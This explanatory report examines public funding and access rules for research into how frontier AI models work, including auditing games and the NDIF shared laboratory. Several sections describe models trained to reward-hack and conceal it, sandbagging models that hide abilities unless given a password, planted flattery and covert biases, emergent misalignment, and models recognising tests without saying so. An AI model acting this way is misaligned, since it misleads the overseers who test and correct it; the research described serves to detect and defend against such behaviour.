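# Public funding and incentives for research into how frontier AI systems work

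## What it means to understand an AI system, and who pays for the research

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that no engineer picked. During training, an algorithm runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction for the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Later rounds of training reward some answers above others. Engineers write the algorithm, choose the text and design the rewards. The finished network can add two numbers or decline a dangerous request, though engineers never wrote a procedure for either.

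A programmer can point to the line of ordinary software that does addition, but a developer of a neural network can print out every weight and still not know which ones do it. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes such systems as black boxes even to programmers, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the same about the company's own model, Claude.

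There are two gaps in what people know about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some facts are unknown even to the developer. Others are in the developer's files, which outside researchers cannot see. Research funding mostly addresses the first gap, and rules about access mostly address the second.

### Predicting, finding the cause, explaining the training

"Understanding" a model can mean at least three things, and the example of a model adding 36 and 59 is enough to distinguish them.

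Someone who only wants to predict the model's answer can give it ten thousand two-digit sums like this one and count how many it gets right. If it gets nearly all of them right, it will probably answer 95. This requires no knowledge of how the model works internally, but the prediction is only reliable if the tests resemble the problem. A high score on two-digit sums is weak evidence that the model can add twelve-digit numbers or do a sum that appears in a long contract.

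Identifying the internal cause of a model's answer is harder. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the total, the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. Claude used neither a memorised table nor the method taught in school, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account of itself is thus poor evidence of what happened inside it. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing it.

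To check whether an internal pattern causes an answer or merely accompanies it, researchers change the pattern and observe the output. Anthropic's team did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

That leaves the question of why training on text would produce anything like a last-digit path. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied a closely related question in other models. The last digit of a number is its remainder on division by 10, and language models' internal representations of numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. The team trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, changing one ingredient at a time. The repeating pattern appeared every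 time, even when they replaced each number in the text with a random one drawn at the original overall frequencies. But a simple classifier could read the remainder from the pattern only if numbers appeared alongside related words and other numbers, with enough surrounding context, and the network had a suitable design. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer (the design behind most current language models) scored 85 for remainders on division by 10. An LSTM, an older design, stayed at chance on the same text, although its repeating pattern was stronger.

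Fu and colleagues did not study Claude, so this is at best a plausible account of where its last-digit path came from. Their LSTM result also shows that a striking pattern inside a model may be of no use to the computation.

Researchers can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins habitually. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. They compared training outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This explains well how training produced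 the behaviour, but it doesn't identify a mechanism inside the model.

Training a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called "emergent misalignment". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the insides of OpenAI models before and after such training. They found that a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in the model's internal numerical values, most strongly controls the effect. They did not establish what earlier training had produced the feature.

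Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour, mainly by examining the computations inside it. The addition paths and the toxic persona are typical findings. System science is the study of how whole AI systems behave, including how training shapes them and how agents (models that take actions) work with tools and with each other. The goblin investigation is an example. The two categories overlap, and *Convergent Evolution* could belong to either.

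Both are research on AI, which is easy to confuse in a budget with research that uses AI as a tool. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research of each kind. It granted $9 million to Northeastern University for a shared laboratory where researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. It also supports an institute led by Cornell University that uses language models, simulations and experimental data to speed up the discovery of new materials. The materials research won't explain why a language model says it carries the 1 when it does the addition another way.

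### What each level of access can answer

How much of this research an outsider can do depends on what access the developer gives. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing, by way of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

A researcher with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but they can't show that no such input exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

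Access to output probabilities adds a little. Before producing each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, but a black-box user sees only the token that comes out. A researcher who can see the probabilities can tell how close the model came to doing something else, such as whether 95 was nearly certain or narrowly beat 85. The gain is largest for rare behaviour. A particular answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts would take thousands of queries to catch, whereas the probabilities give its likelihood directly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even this limited access carries a risk for the developer, because an evaluator can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

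Fine-tuning access lets a researcher train the model further on chosen examples, and so test what it could do if someone altered it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses them may still be able to fulfill them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

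White-box access means being able to read and alter a model's internal values and weights. The addition study needed this access, which lets researchers investigate what inside a model causes its behavior. It can also supply evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With it, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal values. If no classifier can, that kind of pandering is unlikely. This is stronger evidence than many transcripts without pandering, though it depends on the classifier being good enough to find a distinction that is there.

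Later experiments have measured how much deeper access helps, but the work is still difficult with it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words.

Access to training data and internal records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, lets researchers trace where a model's behaviour came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative levels and outside-the-box access as separate. The distinction matters in practice because anyone can download an open-weight model and have complete white-box access to it while knowing almost nothing about what went into it.

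Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Working at the University of Bonn, they found internal features like OpenAI's toxic persona in four open-weight models. Amplifying one such feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, against a maximum of 35% after training on harmful advice. The team then wanted to know which training texts had produced these features. The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the team searched one million web documents from a public collection instead. The documents that activated the features most strongly were recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably reproduce the misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same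 content did. The developers could check whether their models had been trained on those stories, since they have access to the actual training data, which is what OpenAI's staff searched when they investigated their goblins.

The labels for types of access to AI systems are not settled. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a form of white-box access, Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box", and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A law or contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore guarantees little unless it specifies what the researcher may do.

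Developers can also give researchers white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which researchers run their analyses on the developer's servers and never get a copy, though they say that designing a secure and flexible interface for this is an open problem. For now, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much access to give.

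### Why public money, and why perhaps not

Developers, governments and foundations fund this research. One foundation, Schmidt Sciences, funds academics and nonprofits through a competition in which some teams hide deceptive behaviour in models and others try to detect it. For AI as a whole, private funding far exceeds public funding. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and private AI investment at over $109 billion in 2024. Neither figure shows how much went to research into how models work.

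In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) addressed the government's role when there is already so much private money. He told a US House committee that the amount of money matters less than what it buys. Companies naturally put more effort into commercial applications than into a general understanding of how models reach decisions, which he called a market failure.

Developers underinvest in this research because its benefits spill over to others. Once a finding is public, anyone can use it without leaving less for anyone else, so the developer that paid for it captures only part of its value. Suppose a study costs 10 and is worth 4 to the developer that might carry it out and 30 to everyone, including that developer. Society would gain 20 on balance, but the developer would lose 6, so it does not do the study. It does not help much if the study is worth 4 to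 each of five developers. Its total value to them is 20, twice the cost, but each does better by waiting for a rival to pay. A government can get the study done by paying the 10, or in principle by paying a little over 6 and leaving the developer to cover the rest.

The Bonn study is a fair example of spillover. Vetter and colleagues took a model-comparison method from the OpenAI team and applied it to models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. OpenAI had paid to develop the method and earned nothing from this use of it.

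But developers also have commercial reasons to fund this research themselves, because customers want products that behave. OpenAI paid for the goblin investigation and published the results. It was trying to fix a commercial service, and the work also gave it new tools for auditing its models. Casper and colleagues add that closer scrutiny can earn a developer credibility and help it diagnose faults better. Anthropic and OpenAI already employ interpretability teams, and Anthropic calls this research one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments. If the study in the example were worth 12 to the developer instead of 4, the developer would do it without public funding. A government that paid the 10 anyway would produce no new knowledge and would free 10 in the developer's budget for something else, possibly training a bigger model.

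Watney does not estimate which number is closer to the truth. Neither does the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo that recommends putting interpretability on the federal list of high-risk research that industry is unlikely to fund for lack of quick commercial returns. The University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority* argues that federal and company funding complement each other, because federal grants get risky ideas started and companies develop the ones that work. A university has an obvious stake in that view. *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, holds that academics have the right incentives but lack the computing hardware.

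The answer probably differs from study to study. A developer has a strong reason to find out why its own product talks about goblins. It has much less reason to study a competitor's model, publish a result that embarrasses it, or spend years on a method that won't lead to a product. For that kind of work, the figure of 4 looks more realistic than the figure of 12.

Additionality is economists' term for the share of funded research that would not have happened without the funding. If a government pays 10 each for ten studies and developers would have carried out four of them anyway, additionality is 60%, and the government has spent 100 to get six new studies. If each new study is worth 30, the six are worth 180, more than the programme cost. At these prices and values, the programme would break even at an additionality of one third, even if the money spent on the other studies were wasted.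 Additionality is hard to estimate, however, because nobody can observe what developers would have done without the funding.

The form of payment also affects who carries the risk of failure. Push funding pays for research before any result is known, as with the NSF grant to Northeastern, so the funder carries the risk. Pull funding is promised for a result and paid only if someone delivers it, as with a prize or an advance market commitment, in which a buyer pledges to purchase a product that does not yet exist. The researcher then carries the risk and will want compensation for it. If a study costs 10 and has an even chance of success, a prize has to exceed 20 before the attempt is worth making for the money alone. The funder must also be able to define success in advance, which is easier for "find the flaw hidden in this model" than for "explain how it adds".

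Governments, foundations and companies have tried or proposed the following instruments.

| Instrument | What it gives researchers | Form of payment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory | Computing power and white-box access to open-weight models | Push | National Deep Inference Fabric |
| Grants tied to national security | Money for research | Push | AI Forge |
| Many small grants, or one large institute | Money for research | Push | UK Alignment Project; Resolution |
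| Legal duty to open up | Data or access that a developer might otherwise refuse | None | European Union law |
| Independent audits and government testing | Outside examination of models and company practices | None, or fees | US bills and laws |
| Access by permission, with a safe harbour | Access on the company's terms, and protection from lawsuits or account suspension | Mostly none | Company programmes |
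| Prizes, purchase commitments, procurement | Payment or sales in return for results | Pull | US proposals |
| Tax credits for research | A lower cost of doing the work, whatever it finds | Push | US proposals |

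## What outside researchers can find with deeper access: the auditing experiments

Searching an ordinary model for hidden faults and finding none reveals little, because the model may be sound or the search may have been poor. Researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden property into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can check the second team's findings. If teams with different kinds of access play the same game, comparing their results also gives some idea of how much each kind of access helped.

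### The first game and its limits

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an early game of this kind. The researchers gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams of people searched the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* uses two ideas from the experiment, teaching a model a behaviour through documents that describe it and then training the model not to confess.

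Two of the techniques in the 2025 study count as black-box because they don't require access to the model's internals. They can't be used through an ordinary chat window, though, because the auditor has to control the raw text going into the model. Developers train a chat model to write the assistant's side of a conversation. The auditor can instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a passage outside any conversation. A model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may still reveal it in these other kinds of text.

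The game showed that people can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Three of the four teams succeeded. If the teams worked independently and had the same chance of success, that chance could be anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). Comparing the teams by level of access is even less informative, because nobody can tell whether a team failed for lack of access, skill or luck. The game also used only one artificial model and no harmless model for comparison, so it could not measure false alarms.

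### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, included harmless models in its own auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studies models that "sandbag", or hide their abilities during tests. A developer misled by the results could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

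A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three models were harmless. A blue team of the same size received all five and had to say which were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win outright, it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

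The blue team had the models' weights from the start. For the first 160 person-hours it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine internal values, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It gave each of the three harmless models a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers. After a further 80 hours, with training allowed, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

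Most of the methods the blue team tried failed against the red team's models. Fine-tuning worked best. The blue team trained a model on a single correct worked answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. This exposed the sandbagger that the team had been ready to release. The team ran out of time to try the check on the other sandbagger, but later analysis showed that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 points on the one test where it was underperforming. Some harmless models also improved, one by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a jump in score does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, but they are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging.

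The blue team already had a correct clue from the models' internal values in the first phase. It had trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses those values to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probe gave high deception scores to the sandbagger that the team then cleared. But the probe also gave false alarms on other models, and the team did not trust it enough to act on it. Access to a model's internals is less useful when nobody can validate the tools used to read them.

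Fine-tuning access may not explain the whole increase from one correct answer to two, because the blue team also had more time with the same five models.

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates because they had only one blue team and ten models across the practice round and the final. In the practice round, which used easier models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 hours and raised no false alarms. They add that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that came to underperform in another way.

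### Replacing the human teams with an AI investigator

People can play each auditing game only once because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI investigator can start afresh each time. Bricken and colleagues had already used AI investigators to audit the 2025 reward-hacking model, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models.

Each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours. One flatters its users, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. All 56 started as Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the models not to confess it, which gives four versions of each. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. A run counts as a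 success if another language model judges any of the ten to be right, which is a generous standard. Each set of tools got 896 trials, 16 on each model.

| What the investigator could use | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text from many machine-written prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's messages, prompted in the same way | Black-box | 53.2% |
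| Chat, plus replies with forced opening words, prompted in the same way | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering internal values to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to write varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

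One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal values into features that people can label. With each of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

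These figures are evidence against the assumption that more access always means more findings, though the investigator was partly responsible. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve.

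How a fault is introduced into a model affects the success of an audit at least as much as the choice of tools. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group more closely resembles a frontier model with a naturally occurring fault.

### Faults that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a fault that arises in ordinary training, because planting it leaves traces that an ordinary fault may not. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a secret word, then found the word by looking for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from the prompt.

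In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on such faults. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, and had an AI agent pick out strange answers and edit the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misread a short piece of code that defined a function with parameters named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

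The team then showed the original conversation and a proposed edit to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour. In some trials, Opus could also consult one of three tools that read the target model's internal values. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved Opus's predictions here, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. One tool's outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

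This result is more credible because the same researchers had helped build two of the three tools. But the study covers only part of what white-box access allows. Opus could read internal values but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. This ruled out interventions like Anthropic's swap of Texas for California. The study also used only behaviours that have a clean explanation in the prompt, and anyone with black-box access can look for those directly for roughly $1 to $2 per investigation.

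White-box tools matter most when changing the prompt can't settle the question. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes such a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal numerical values into English to look for signs that the model was treating a scenario as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected such signs more than 5% of the time, but in most of them the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. An outsider reading only the transcripts would have missed the discrepancy. Still, the finding is better treated as a lead than as a measurement, because Anthropic was auditing its own model, had no planted answer to check against, and used one of the three tools that gave Karvonen and colleagues no improvement.

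### The argument for access and its price

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024, before any of these games, partly because it makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, while a black-box auditor has to guess. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this calculation on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones. Black-box auditors also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so they may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter. And a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

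Casper and colleagues also worried about precedent. As far as the public knew, external audits of the leading models had so far been black-box, and common practices tend to become regulation. A weak audit could then do harm by giving people unearned confidence in a system. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

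The later experiments partly support each side. Black-box tools clearly performed best in the largest comparison, and Casper and colleagues had conceded that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. In AISI's game, however, the most useful method was fine-tuning, which black-box access does not include. A tool with a low average can still be useful because different methods find different faults, and an auditor with white-box access can use the black-box methods too.

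*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system would behave in practice, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. This argument allows for more access in particular cases but doesn't specify which.

The main risk is a leak. A developer could lose trade secrets to a competitor, and if the weights themselves got out, anyone could misuse the model. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of protection:

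- Auditors could work remotely on the developer's servers, perhaps by writing their tests against a mock model and having the developer run them on the real one.
- Auditors could work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- Law and contract could bind auditors, as they do in finance, through confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. The developer's own staff may be the greater danger to its secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

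Even a remote auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, so a developer needs grounds to refuse certain requests, and someone has to judge whether a refusal is fair. The only answer to the concern about cost is that other industries already pay for on-site inspection. That precedent doesn't establish how much inspection would cost here, and a small research group might be unable to afford it.

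Even with better security, developers may refuse access because an audit could reveal that a product is weak or that they were careless, which could damage their reputation and perhaps expose them to legal liability. Casper and colleagues conclude that without legal requirements developers have strong incentives to limit access. Both AISI and Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the problem by building their games on open-weight models. Their results are therefore evidence about methods, but don't show how well an outsider could use them through an interface that a reluctant developer controls.

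### A funder that asks for proof

In its 2026 call for interpretability research, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. The foundation required tools to outperform black-box baselines, which don't use the model's weights. That is a demanding condition given the results above. It also welcomed negative results showing where black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

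Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply until 26 May 2026, and could ask for computing power in place of some of the money. This is push funding. Grantees file progress reports, but the foundation says its meetings with them are not evaluations. It described the programme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment, and promised decisions for summer 2026. It does not appear to have published a list of awards by early October.

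The red and blue teams belong to a separate and much smaller scheme. In *Red Team*, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, NDIF (the shared laboratory at Northeastern University) and Cadenza Labs invited red teams to build collections of lies told by language models. Blue teams then compete to detect when a model lied. A selected red team receives a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 of computing, and may get another $15,000 if its collection meets an agreed specification. The last payment is pull funding, in a programme that otherwise pays in advance.

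The blue teams work blind because, as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains, they have to show that their tools reveal deception they did not know about in advance. A researcher who has the answers can adjust a detector until its output matches them. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a detector that has no ability to spot lies, and each version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the researcher reports only that version, it will look like a discovery, but it will fail on lies that nobody has labelled yet.

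AISI's game shows the same danger in a milder form. After the blue team learned which models were sandbagging, it tried more techniques, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that those techniques would have won the game.

However, blinding can't make a planted lie resemble a natural one. A blue team could win by spotting traces of the red team's training, and its detector might then fail on a model that nobody had tampered with. The competition asks for lies that models produce themselves rather than false statements that people write for them, which should help. The red team must also show that the model "knew" the truth when it said something false, since otherwise the collection would mix lies with mistakes. AISI could prove hidden ability with a password, but proving that a model lied will depend on how each red team builds its collection.

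## A public laboratory for open models: the National Deep Inference Fabric

AISI and the team behind the 56 test models built their auditing games on open-weight models, whose internals they could examine without asking permission. Large open-weight models also require a lot of hardware, however. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama 3.1 405B, the company's largest model of 2024, but its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a processor (GPU) common in well-funded AI laboratories, holds 80 gigabytes, so a university group would need eleven of them just to load the model.

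The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for copies of open models that many researchers can share. Its $9 million grant to Northeastern University in 2024 set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, dates the award from May 2024 to the end of April 2028. NSF commits the money in stages, with $1.6 million at the start and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025.

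The grant covers a computing service, a software library called NNsight, and a training programme that Northeastern runs with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. The computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose machines NSF also funds. The service is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware, but the NSF-funded machines are for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

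### How an experiment reaches the model

NDIF lets outsiders run experiments on open models like the one in which Anthropic replaced Texas with California inside Claude. A simpler version for Llama 3.1 405B uses two prompts, one asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the other for the capital of the state containing Oakland. The model processes each prompt through 126 layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researcher would copy the activations that layer 60 produces at the last word of the Oakland prompt into the same place in the Dallas run, then see whether the answer changes.

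Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the steps such a request goes through:

1. The researcher's laptop downloads an outline of the model, with its layers but without its weights.
2. The researcher writes the experiment in PyTorch, the standard programming toolkit for neural networks, inside a marked block of code. NNsight does not execute these lines. It records each one as a step to carry out later.
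3. When the block ends, NNsight packs the recorded steps into a small file and sends it to NDIF.
4. The server passes the file to all the GPUs that hold the model, each of which has a slice of the weights. The model runs, and the researcher's steps run in between its own.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher asked to save, in this case the model's scores for the next word.

If the answer to the Dallas question changes from Austin to Sacramento, information that determines the answer had reached that position by layer 60. If the answer stays the same, the model may keep the information somewhere else at that layer, or look it up later. The researcher can repeat the copy at other layers to find out. This method is cruder than Anthropic's swap because it copies everything at that position, not only the representation of the state.

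The recorded experiment is called an intervention graph. To define it, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write the model's own computation as a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations, and E the arrows that connect them without forming a loop. An edit is a second, smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′), joined to the first by two sets of arrows. "Getters" (G ⊆ V × A′) carry values out of the model into the researcher's operations, and "setters" (S ⊆ V′ × A) carry the results back in. In the Dallas example, a getter reads layer 60 in the Oakland run and a setter feeds the copy to layer 61 in the Dallas run.

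An edit is valid only if the value it reads doesn't depend on the value it changes. A researcher can't read layer 80 and write the result into layer 60 of the same run, because each layer would have to be computed before the other.

NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations, and researchers can also use it to calculate gradients (how much a small change in one value would alter another) or to train small additional components. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to a high value and gave it the words "The truth is the". The model continued with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention took three lines of code, compared with six in ordinary PyTorch. Adding one setting sends the same code to NDIF instead of running it locally, so a researcher can develop a method on a small model and then try it on a large one.

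### Why one shared copy is cheaper

A supercomputing centre normally allocates whole machines, so each user loads a separate copy of the model, and the machine sits idle while the user studies the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine that can hold the model costs $30 an hour and each experiment takes 30 seconds. A researcher who books the machine for an hour and runs five experiments pays $6 for each. If many researchers share the machine and keep it fully busy, it runs 120 experiments an hour at 25 cents each. Even if they keep it busy only a quarter of the time, each experiment costs $1.

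Loading a model adds to the waste. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran a standard experiment on Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, loading the model took 6 seconds and running the experiment took a third of a second. In another test, on models of up to 66 billion parameters (roughly, weights), loading time grew almost in proportion to size. On NDIF, loading time was negligible because the models were already in memory. Sending the request over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

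Researchers can share one copy of a model only if they can't interfere with each other. Anthropic's internal Garçon system also lets researchers alter models remotely, but it runs whatever code they write, so each user needs a separate copy. NDIF accepts only intervention graphs, which change a single run without altering the stored model. Petals, another alternative, spreads a model over volunteers' computers. It matched NDIF's speed when running a model without interventions but was much slower with them, because it had to send the model's internal values to the researcher's machine and back.

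The saving is smaller for the largest models. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four models in mid-2026. It marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". The labels suggest that the warm models are on standby and must be loaded into GPU memory on request. NDIF's hardware would explain this, since it has one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which together hold about 1,130 gigabytes, and six machines with four older GPUs each. Llama 3.1 405B alone would fill most of the newer machine. Researchers may therefore have to wait for the models they are least able to run themselves.

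### What researchers study, and what they have done with the service

The case for NDIF rests on the claim that researchers study small models because they can't run big ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability and kept the 184 that reported experiments on the internals of open-weight language models. They noted the largest model studied in each work and compared these models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing gets 25%.

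Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Only a few studied models that scored 70% or above, although such models were available to download by then. The median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024.

The survey shows that research lagged behind the available models, but not that a lack of hardware was the reason. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that groups with good GPUs could already study models of up to 70 billion parameters, so a lack of hardware can't explain all the work on models far below that size. Some researchers choose small models because they are easier to take apart, and a free server won't change their minds. The survey also samples only one review's citations and ends in 2024. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract from Northeastern, still relies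 on the same 184 papers. More recent work has used somewhat larger models. The studies of planted behaviours and strange answers described above used models of 70 billion and 27 billion parameters, still well short of the size at which NDIF is hardest to replace. David Bau, who leads the project, puts that size at about 100 billion in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024).

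By mid-2026 NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. The papers study topics such as how models represent the same concept in different languages and how they keep track of what people believe. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims over 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. NDIF does not give a number of users on its site. The closest figure is the membership of its online discussion group, about 1,200 people, many of whom may never have run an experiment.

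The paper count is hard to interpret for a similar reason. NNsight is free software that runs on any suitable computer, so some of those papers probably never used the NSF-funded machines. Others used the machines for models that the researchers could have run on their own hardware. The number of papers that studied a model too big for the researchers' own hardware would indicate additionality, but NDIF's headline figures don't separate those papers out.

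### The models NDIF cannot host

The most obvious objection to NDIF is that it lacks the models people most want to understand. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) conceded at the launch that OpenAI and Google had not opened ChatGPT and Gemini to outside research, so users would study models from companies such as Meta and Mistral.

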